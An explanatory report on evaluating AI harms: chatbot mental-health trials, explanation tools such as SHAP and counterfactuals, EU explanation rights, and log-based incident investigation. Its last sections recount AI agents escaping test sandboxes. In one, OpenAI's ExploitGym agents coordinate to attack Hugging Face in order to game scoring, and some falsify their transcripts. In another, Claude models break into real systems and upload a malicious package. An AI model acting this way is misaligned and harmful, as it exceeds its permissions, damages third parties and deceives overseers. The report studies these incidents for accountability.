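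Health records could cover far more people and record illness rather than survey answers. Researchers might start with 500 patients admitted for psychosis, match each to several similar people without it, and compare their earlier chatbot use. But doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the records often don't show whether a patient used one. Early psychosis might also lead people to use chatbots more. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on one patient, treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. It calls for population studies of how common such harm is and suggests that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use and how often.

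| Study | Cause or association | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Cause for voice and topic; association for heavy use | Under-18s, people not fluent in English, the 61% who did not finish |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Cause, but too small to detect modest effects | Too few people to study any vulnerable group |
| Kirk and colleagues | Cause, for how strongly the AI seeks a relationship | Under-18s, people outside the UK |
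| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Cause, for one purpose-built app | People who are not students |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cause, for two weeks without AI assistants | Light users, and anyone unwilling to stop for $40 a week |
| Zhang and colleagues | Association | Users of other services, the 63% who did not answer again |
| *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* | Neither; a possible contribution in one case | Everyone except one patient |

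People who depend most on a chatbot are probably the least willing to give it up for $40 a week, so the newest trial may have missed the people who would be most affected by stopping.

### Harm to a few people

Even a perfect trial can miss serious harm if it reports only an average. Suppose a chatbot lowers distress by 2 points on a 100-point scale for 95 per cent of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 5 per cent. The average change is (0.95 × −2) + (0.05 × 20) = −0.9, so the chatbot appears mildly helpful. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 41.5 per cent of the written answers from people who gave up AI for two weeks described better social interactions, but 8.8 per cent described worse or mixed ones.

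Researchers can look for such differences by analysing groups separately, provided they know which groups to examine and have enough people in each. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If researchers test 20 groups with no true differences, they should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Many studies don't analyse groups separately. Of the 34 device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, only nine reported results for any subgroup, and only three did so by race or ethnicity.

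Rare harms need much larger samples. For a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who suffer the harm without the system and p₂ is the share who suffer it with the system. The table shows how many people a trial needs to detect a doubling of the risk.

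| Harmed without the system | Harmed with the system | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

None of the chatbot trials is nearly large enough to meet the last two rows. If a chatbot caused a psychiatric emergency in one user in 1,000 each month, Fang and colleagues would have expected about one case among the 981 people who finished, and they could not have told whether the chatbot had caused it. Their results therefore have little bearing on the deaths over which families have sued chatbot companies.

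Researchers also have to protect trial participants. Kirk and colleagues were right to monitor theirs continuously, but the monitoring may have made the chatbot safer than it would be for someone using it alone.

An operator with hundreds of millions of users could get a large enough sample by releasing a new safeguard to a random half of them a few weeks before the rest. It would then have to find out what happened in users' lives outside the chat, for instance by linking consenting users' accounts to hospital records.

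### What a deployer can do cheaply

Most organisations don't need a research budget to get a comparison group. A benefits office with eight branches is unlikely to train all its staff in the same week, so it will introduce the model in stages anyway, and the branches still waiting can serve as the comparison. The office can draw lots for the order, which costs nothing. If the manager chose the order instead, the best-run branches might go first and make the model look better than it is. The office should decide beforehand which outcomes to compare, such as late payments and rent arrears, and record them in the waiting branches too.

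An experiment with eight branches is small, however many claimants they serve, because one bad manager or one local factory closure can affect everybody in a branch. Randomising individual applications gives a more precise answer. After the rollout, the office could handle a random 10 per cent of its applications the old way, without the model. With 2,000 of these applications a year and 18,000 scored by the model, the office would almost certainly detect a rise in late payments from 5 to 7 per cent. It would probably miss a rise from 5 to 5.5 per cent, which would still mean 90 more late payments a year.

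A hospital can first run a model silently, recording its alerts without showing them to staff, and later compare them with patients' diagnoses. The hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied did this with the old version of Epic's sepsis model after switching to the new one. A silent run cannot show how doctors will react to alerts, but it can help a hospital choose a suitable alert threshold before staff start using the model. The score at which the new version caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than expected or overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

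Cajas Ordóñez suggests that before buying a device, a hospital ask the seller for the registration number and main endpoint of the device's trial, and ask whether the participants resemble the hospital's own patients and whom the trial excluded. If the seller has no trial, the hospital can make a staggered introduction a condition of the purchase and agree in advance what result would stop the introduction. It has to look at the results while some wards are still waiting, because once every ward has the device, there are none left to compare against.

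## Explanation tools for single decisions

A comparison between branches could show that the benefits office's model makes late payments more common, but not why the model flagged the single mother. Explanation tools are designed for that question. Three well-known kinds are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which suit models that score people from a table of facts, such as age, income and address. The written reasoning of language models is a different kind of evidence. All three tools feed the model many versions of a case and record the scores, so black-box access is enough.

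### Local approximation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016. It replaces a complicated model with a simple formula that behaves similarly for cases close to the one in question. To explain why a lender's model gave an applicant a low score, the software takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the application, with different incomes, postcodes and so on.
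2. It runs each copy through the lender's model and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the scores.

If f(z) is the model's score for a copy z, g(z) is the simple formula's score and w(z) is the copy's weight, the software chooses the formula that makes this total as small as possible:

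Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of −0.2 for a postcode means that having that postcode lowers the score by about 0.2 among applications like this one.

The result depends on how far the copies are allowed to differ from the original. Suppose the model adds 0.2 to the score of anyone who earns at least €1,500 a month and otherwise ignores income, and an applicant earns €1,450. If the copies' incomes range from €1,430 to €1,470, they all get the same score, and income appears not to matter. If the incomes range from €1,000 to €1,900, some copies get the extra 0.2, and income appears to matter a lot.

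### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the inputs as players. The amount to divide is the difference between one person's score and the average score. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the formula for the share of input i:

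φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

N is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S of N that excludes input i. The term v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when i also becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

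Suppose a lender's model has only two inputs, income and postcode, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.45. The average score is 0.50. For one applicant, the average score is 0.60 given only her income, 0.35 given only her postcode and 0.30 given both, so the lender refuses her. We can learn her income first or her postcode first.

| Order | Change from income | Change from postcode |
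|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.025 | −0.225 |

The two values add up to −0.20, the whole difference between her score and the average. The small positive value for income averages two opposite effects. Her income raises the expected score when her postcode is unknown but lowers it once the postcode is known. A letter saying "your income counted slightly in your favour" would report the SHAP value correctly but would be a poor guide to what would happen if her income changed.

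With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to consider, so software often works from a random sample of them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would change the decision. The software searches for inputs similar to the original ones that lead to a different decision, then reports the closest one it finds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account.

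This is easier to understand than a SHAP value, but the applicant is likely to read more into it than it contains. She may plan to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. That plan assumes the model would treat her the same at 34 as at 32, and that $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. Neither has to be true of a complicated model, and she cannot tell from the letter whether they are.

### What the lender example leaves open

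The SHAP value of −0.225 shows that the applicant's postcode lowered her score, but not whether postcode stands in for ethnicity. To find out, an investigator would need to know the ethnicity of applicants in different postcodes. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants from her postcode belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. Postcode could then be standing in for ethnicity, but it could also reflect local unemployment. A fair-lending team would retrain the model without postcodes and check whether the gap between ethnic groups shrank and how much accuracy fell.

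Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanations of a finished model can never certify that its reasoning is fair. Whether a model treats someone fairly depends partly on what would have happened if that person had belonged to another group, and observational data cannot settle this without assumptions about causes. For example, an applicant from an ethnic minority might have lived somewhere else if she had belonged to the majority. A suspicious explanation can still be a good reason to investigate.

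The SHAP values also do not show whether the refusal was a mistake. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. SHAP addresses only the first question. The second depends on whether people like her repay their loans, and a lender that refuses them all has no records of that.

The two values also do not show whether the refusal harmed her. She may have lost her home, or borrowed the money elsewhere the next day on the same terms.

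### Why explanations disagree

The methods often disagree because they measure different things. In the earlier example of the €1,500 threshold, suppose half of all applicants earn at least that much. For the applicant on €1,450, the three methods would give these results:

| Method | Result for income |
|---|---|
| LIME, very similar copies | No effect |
| LIME, more varied copies | Higher income, higher score |
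| SHAP | −0.10 compared with the average |
| Counterfactual, if 0.2 would change the decision | Earn €50 more |

All four results are correct, yet a claimant who saw only the first would conclude that her income was irrelevant.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that LIME's results also vary because the method samples its copies at random. Martens and colleagues give the example of an approximate SHAP explanation that lists different "important" inputs when run with two different random seeds. Anyone relying on such a result should repeat the calculation several times and discard findings that change between runs.

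SHAP results also depend on how the inputs are grouped. Hwang and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important input when the SHAP calculation used exact ages, but it fell to fifth when the researchers sorted ages into 12 bands without changing anything else. Learning someone's age band can move the expected score less than learning their exact age, because the band describes more people. For example, few of a lender's applicants may be exactly 30, while most are under 50.

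That comparison concerns one person and was chosen as an illustration. In larger tests, age moved by as many as 20 places, but the researchers had retrained the model for each grouping, so part of the movement may reflect a real change in how the model used age.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because there are two common ways to calculate v(S). Suppose a model receives ethnicity and postcode but uses only postcode. Everyone in one postcode belongs to the same ethnic group, and nobody from that group lives anywhere else. The average score is 0.50, and people in that postcode score 0.30.

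- One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs from the people who share the known ones. Learning someone's ethnicity then reveals the postcode, so each input gets −0.10.
- The other version fills in unknown inputs from the whole population, whether or not the combination is realistic. Postcode gets −0.20 and ethnicity gets zero.

An auditor who used the first version might accuse the lender of using ethnicity directly, while one who used the second might clear it, even though the lender refuses exactly the same people as it would if it used ethnicity. The second version is the common one, according to Günther and colleagues. It can also produce unrealistic profiles, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

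Even a stable SHAP value may not show how the score would change if an input changed. Günther and colleagues plotted SHAP values for age from a model that predicts heart disease, using one patient and 50 similar ones. The values rose with age, so a doctor might conclude that the model predicts higher risk for older patients. But when the researchers increased only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of other inputs had changed too, and the plot for age did not include them. Such a plot reliably shows how the prediction would change only if the model is additive, meaning that each input's effect is the same whatever the other inputs are. The two-input lending model is not additive, because the effect of income depends on the postcode.

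Choosing the most faithful method may not avoid these problems. A common test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check that the output changes a lot. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, found no clear link between how faithful an explanation is and how well it reveals racial bias. Some methods scored better on faithfulness but were consistently worse at identifying bias.

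### Choosing among valid counterfactuals

One refusal can have many valid counterfactuals, and the "smallest" change depends on how the provider measures size. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the changes that would get her a loan are:

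| Change | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €3,000 more and be a man | 2 | 1.04 |
| Earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older | 3 | 1.02 |

The first explanation changes fewer inputs, but the second is smaller by distance, which accounts for how much each input changes. Both measures of size are standard. A woman who receives only the second explanation has no reason to suspect that the model uses her sex.

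Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving any explanation other than the one that ranks first under the provider's real procedure. They examined how well an outside auditor could detect it with full access to the procedure, with partial access, and with the explanation alone. Detection was extremely difficult even with full access. Honest explanations varied so much that cherry-picked ones often did not stand out on the usual measures of quality. An auditor who reproduces the provider's explanation shows that it is valid, but not that the provider disclosed the most relevant one.

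Researchers have also shown that people who control a model or its data can deliberately make its explanations misleading.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible and standardised procedures over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards. A regulator could require lenders to fix their measure of size and their rule for breaking ties before they see any applications. An auditor with black-box access can also test more directly, with a paired test that changes only the woman's sex. The auditor should compare the scores as well as the decisions, because in this example changing her sex alone would not have been enough for approval without a higher income.

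### Whether explanations help people notice bias

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but a model that predicted everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

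The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each, along with the model's predictions, and asked who would pass. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who made the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other traits, and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed what the model used.

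The third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two. It also reported more trust in the model than the first group. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the groups that saw more. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model relied on, and nobody fully identified it.

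This study is good evidence that irrelevant detail can make people trust a discriminatory model. The researchers deliberately left out measures of each input's importance, which would have pointed to race and gender, so the study did not test LIME or SHAP. The groups were small, and their ratings of the model's overall bias did not differ significantly.

An older user study, *Explaining Models* (2019), had more encouraging results for explanations of single decisions. Participants rated the fairness of a model's predictions, including some affected by its racial bias. Their ratings distinguished affected from unaffected cases better when they saw an explanation of the particular decision than when they saw one of the whole model. The difference was largest for explanations that showed how changing the inputs would affect the result.

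Both results are consistent with people noticing bias when an explanation shows them the relevant trait. Neither study shows how well people notice bias when the explanation instead shows a substitute for the trait, such as a postcode, which they would have to recognise as suspicious. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that comprehension and trust are inversely related in visual explanations of biased models. Regulators should therefore not treat users' satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that they understood it.

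### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an explanation card to each explanation, setting out which conclusions are safe. Their sample card for a loan refusal, made with a public set of German credit data, advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It then adds three kinds of information:

- The advice stays valid if she saves more than 100 marks, provided she does not open a checking account.
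- Her housing and other credits do not affect the prediction, but a change of job or in the number of her dependants might.
- The model refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason and would give them the same advice.

For SHAP, the card uses the 50 most similar cases. In each case, the software changes one input at a time, such as the patient's age, and draws two lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, a doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age. In the misleading heart disease example, the lines are far apart, which is a sign that the plot should not be read this way.

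The paper proves that a counterfactual gives information about the model if it stays valid across a region of similar cases, and gives none if there is no such region around either the applicant or the suggested change. These results support reporting the region, but they do not show that applicants or doctors understand the cards. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The bar exam experiment is a reason to run them, since extra information can increase trust without improving understanding.

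A card also depends on the provider's honesty, and it describes the model as it is now. If a bank retrains its model next year, it could refuse an applicant who has followed the card's advice exactly.

### Auditing each decision for bias

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a tool that checks each decision separately. The tool replaces an applicant's protected traits, and inputs closely tied to them, with those of the advantaged group, then rescores the application. If the decision changes, the tool flags it for human review.

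Barach tested the tool on census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for reaching the next stage of hiring. The tool's AUC for identifying decisions that protected traits had changed was 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging everyone in a disadvantaged group. Reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest score changes would uncover 55 per cent of the applicants who lost a positive decision because of their protected traits.

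These figures are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes when the tool rescores it, so the tool is tested against its own measurements. It already has both scores for every applicant and could list the rejections that changed, which number about 132 among the 14,653 test decisions. A reviewer who worked through the top 5 per cent would read about 733 decisions to find 73 of these, while the list would contain only those 132.

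The written explanations are weaker than the flags. In Barach's worked case, rescoring raised a rejected applicant's score by 38.1 points, but the three factors the tool named account for only 21.5, so an applicant who relied on the list would miss more than two fifths of the effect. The tool calculates the factors from a simplified version of the scoring system, so they may not add up to the real change.

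Barach also built the scoring systems that the tool audited, and gave them sex and race as inputs. Commercial hiring tools may use less obvious substitutes for these, which the audit would miss unless someone had listed them. Even in Barach's systems, correcting every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 only to 0.449. The ratio stayed far below the 0.8 guideline because inputs that counted as merit, such as education and working hours, were correlated with sex. A decision that the audit doesn't flag may therefore still be part of an unfair pattern.

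### The legal right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out whether they have been subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. If so, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A decision can still be covered when a person is involved. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone.

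In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people are entitled to learn about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

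The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so sending her the algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough. The company must make clear which of her data it used. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

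A company cannot refuse outright by claiming that the information is a trade secret or includes other people's data. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the claimant may see. This could help claimants check what a company tells them. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had recommended disclosing the formula, the value of each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own. A court could examine that list even if the customer were not allowed to see it.

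The ruling does not address how to choose among valid counterfactuals. A lender could truthfully tell the woman in the temporary job that a permanent contract, €1,000 more in pay and being a year older would together have been enough for approval. If the model also uses her sex, it is debatable whether this explanation describes the principles "actually applied", but she would have to suspect that the model uses her sex before she could challenge the explanation on that ground.

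Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People can use it if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, including those used for credit and welfare, even if the decision is not fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

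It is unclear whether this right is in force. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the provisions the Omnibus did not delay began to apply on 2 August 2026, the original date for Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying stand-alone systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A claimant probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then, and should use the GDPR where possible.

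### What a claimant can prove

The benefits office's letter never mentioned an automated decision, so the single mother could start by asking under Article 15 whether one was involved. The office might reply that an investigator made the decision. She could answer that the office drew strongly on the model's score, because the score sent her file to the investigator and payment stopped as a result. The 2023 ruling concerned credit scores and contracts, so she might not win that argument.

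If she does get an explanation, its value depends on what she is trying to prove.

| Her claim | What the explanation can add | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The office used wrong information | Which inputs counted | A copy of her data and proof of the true figures |
| The model used her sex | Strong evidence, if changing only her sex removes the flag | Proof that the office used the same model and inputs in her case |
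| The model used a substitute for her sex | Which inputs to suspect | Scores and outcomes for many other claimants |
| The flag caused her rent debt | Almost nothing | Payment and rent records, and evidence of what staff would have done without the model |

She has the best chance with the first claim. If the explanation shows that a declared income of €2,100 led to the flag and her payslip shows €1,200, she can have the record corrected and has good grounds to contest the decision. The third claim is the hardest to pursue alone, because the explanation covers only her case and the evidence is in other people's files. Still, according to a manual on the website of the Austrian Social Ministry (2025), an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. The explanation can give her enough grounds to ask a court or regulator for the remaining evidence.

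The explanation also has to describe the version of the model that made the decision. Suppose the model flagged her in March, the software company updated it in June, and she complains in September. Running her file through the updated version could produce a different score for different reasons. The office can explain the March flag only if it has kept the old version and the exact inputs that version received.

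## Reconstructing single incidents from logs

The benefits office needs one set of inputs and one version of the model to explain why the model flagged the single mother. An AI agent that has done damage is harder to investigate because it may have taken thousands of steps, each of which can change what it encounters next.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose the office lets an AI agent update case files overnight, and one morning 40 claimants find that their payments have stopped. Four kinds of evidence would help explain why.

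| Evidence | What it establishes | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| A timeline of the agent's inputs, actions and tool use | Whether the agent took the harmful step, and what came just before it | At 02:14 the agent failed to open 40 claimants' documents, then stopped their payments |
| The model version and its instructions | Whether somebody told the agent to act this way, or changed the model shortly before | The instructions are to suspend any case with missing documents |
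| The state of outside systems | Whether the action took effect, and whether a fault elsewhere misled the agent | The document server was down from 02:00 to 03:00 |
| A way to rerun the model | Whether the agent would have acted differently in other circumstances | With the server working, the agent stops no payments |

The timeline alone would put the blame on the agent. The other records show that it followed a careless instruction during an outage.

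An investigator can rerun a single incident to get a comparison case, but needs many reruns because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. If the agent stops the payments in 45 of 50 reruns with the server down and in none of 50 with the server working, the outage clearly made the difference. If it stops them in only 5 of 50 with the server down, the outage still mattered, but the office was also unlucky, since the payments usually continued despite the outage.

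Some causes of an incident never appear in an agent's log, so Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to also keep records of design changes, safeguards and approvals. For example, if a manager had rejected a human check on suspensions because it was too slow, that decision would be part of the explanation. They also warn that the memory systems in today's agents may not keep enough information to trace an incident.

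### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

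At first, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not noticed the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to identify its own agents as the source.

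OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an earlier message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI investigated, made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. In its report, OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

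### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three researchers from outside research organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they did and found. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

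On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not be used to estimate what share of the agents joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, including some duplicates from the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

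Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored its exercises. Press accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the transcripts showed that the agents had worked out how to generate those within hours of finding one another. The agents' written reasoning, unlike a list of their actions, shows that they mistakenly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have scored full marks without attacking anyone.

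The instructions and the exercises help explain why the agents were trying to cheat. The instructions required each agent to use one particular flaw in a piece of software. ExploitGym estimates that using the specified flaw is impossible in about 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises, and the agents that started looking for another way usually had impossible exercises. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions, so the public has only the investigators' summary of them.

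### What the investigators could not establish

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, so the three investigators could have read only a few in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

These agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved.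 Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

The transcripts are not fully reliable. Agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful one would have been harder to detect. Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

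These defects hardly affect the account of the general course of events, which rests on hundreds of transcripts and thousands of messages. Hugging Face's records also provide an outside check, since the company reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July and the transcripts show the agents losing it then. The defects matter more for claims that something did not happen, such as the finding that no agent managed to erase its past actions from the record.

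The investigators could not rerun the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted this unreleased research model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read the agents' stated reasons for attacking Hugging Face, but without the model they could not test whether the agents would have attacked if every exercise had been solvable. If OpenAI still has the encrypted model, supervised reruns may be possible later.

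### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. OpenAI's report mentions that the research model was in training while an earlier message board existed, which is a plausible cause of the agents' behaviour, but no outsider was allowed to look into it.

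OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others.

Critics argue that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation sets the questions, edits the answers and decides whether to invite the investigators back. Some want a neutral body with the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, backed by law if companies do not agree to it. Others object that three people were too few for an incident of this size.

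Wijk and colleagues reply to some of this in their report. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions and credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

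Their statement about redactions is reassuring only about the questions they were allowed to investigate. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

### Anthropic's second look at its own incidents

Anthropic had much fuller access when it investigated four incidents of its own, but it was judging its own models. An outside partner had built hacking exercises for Claude models and told the models they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the victims had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

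Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models often described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic took this as a sign that they believed it. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

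The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic tested the model's claim to be in a simulation in several ways:

- It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. They judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent of its actions.
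- It reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, after adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, roughly the same as before.
- It interrupted the transcript to ask whether the model's actions could cause real harm. The model acknowledged this in 27 per cent of its answers when told that they were private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

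If the model had kept going mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. It abandoned the original upload plan every time only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Anthropic reran the model with four versions of the transcript.

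| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. This is good evidence that the model's assumption of permission was a cause of the attack.

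Reruns can also make a model's conduct look worse than the original log does. In one log, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. If every further ten actions carried the same chance of stopping, about two thirds of the runs would end within 200 actions. But if whatever kept a run going through the first ten actions persisted, that run might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

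The reruns only approximated the incidents. They started many steps into each incident, and in the longer reruns another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems. AI graders judged most of the results. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in the differences between versions than in any single percentage.

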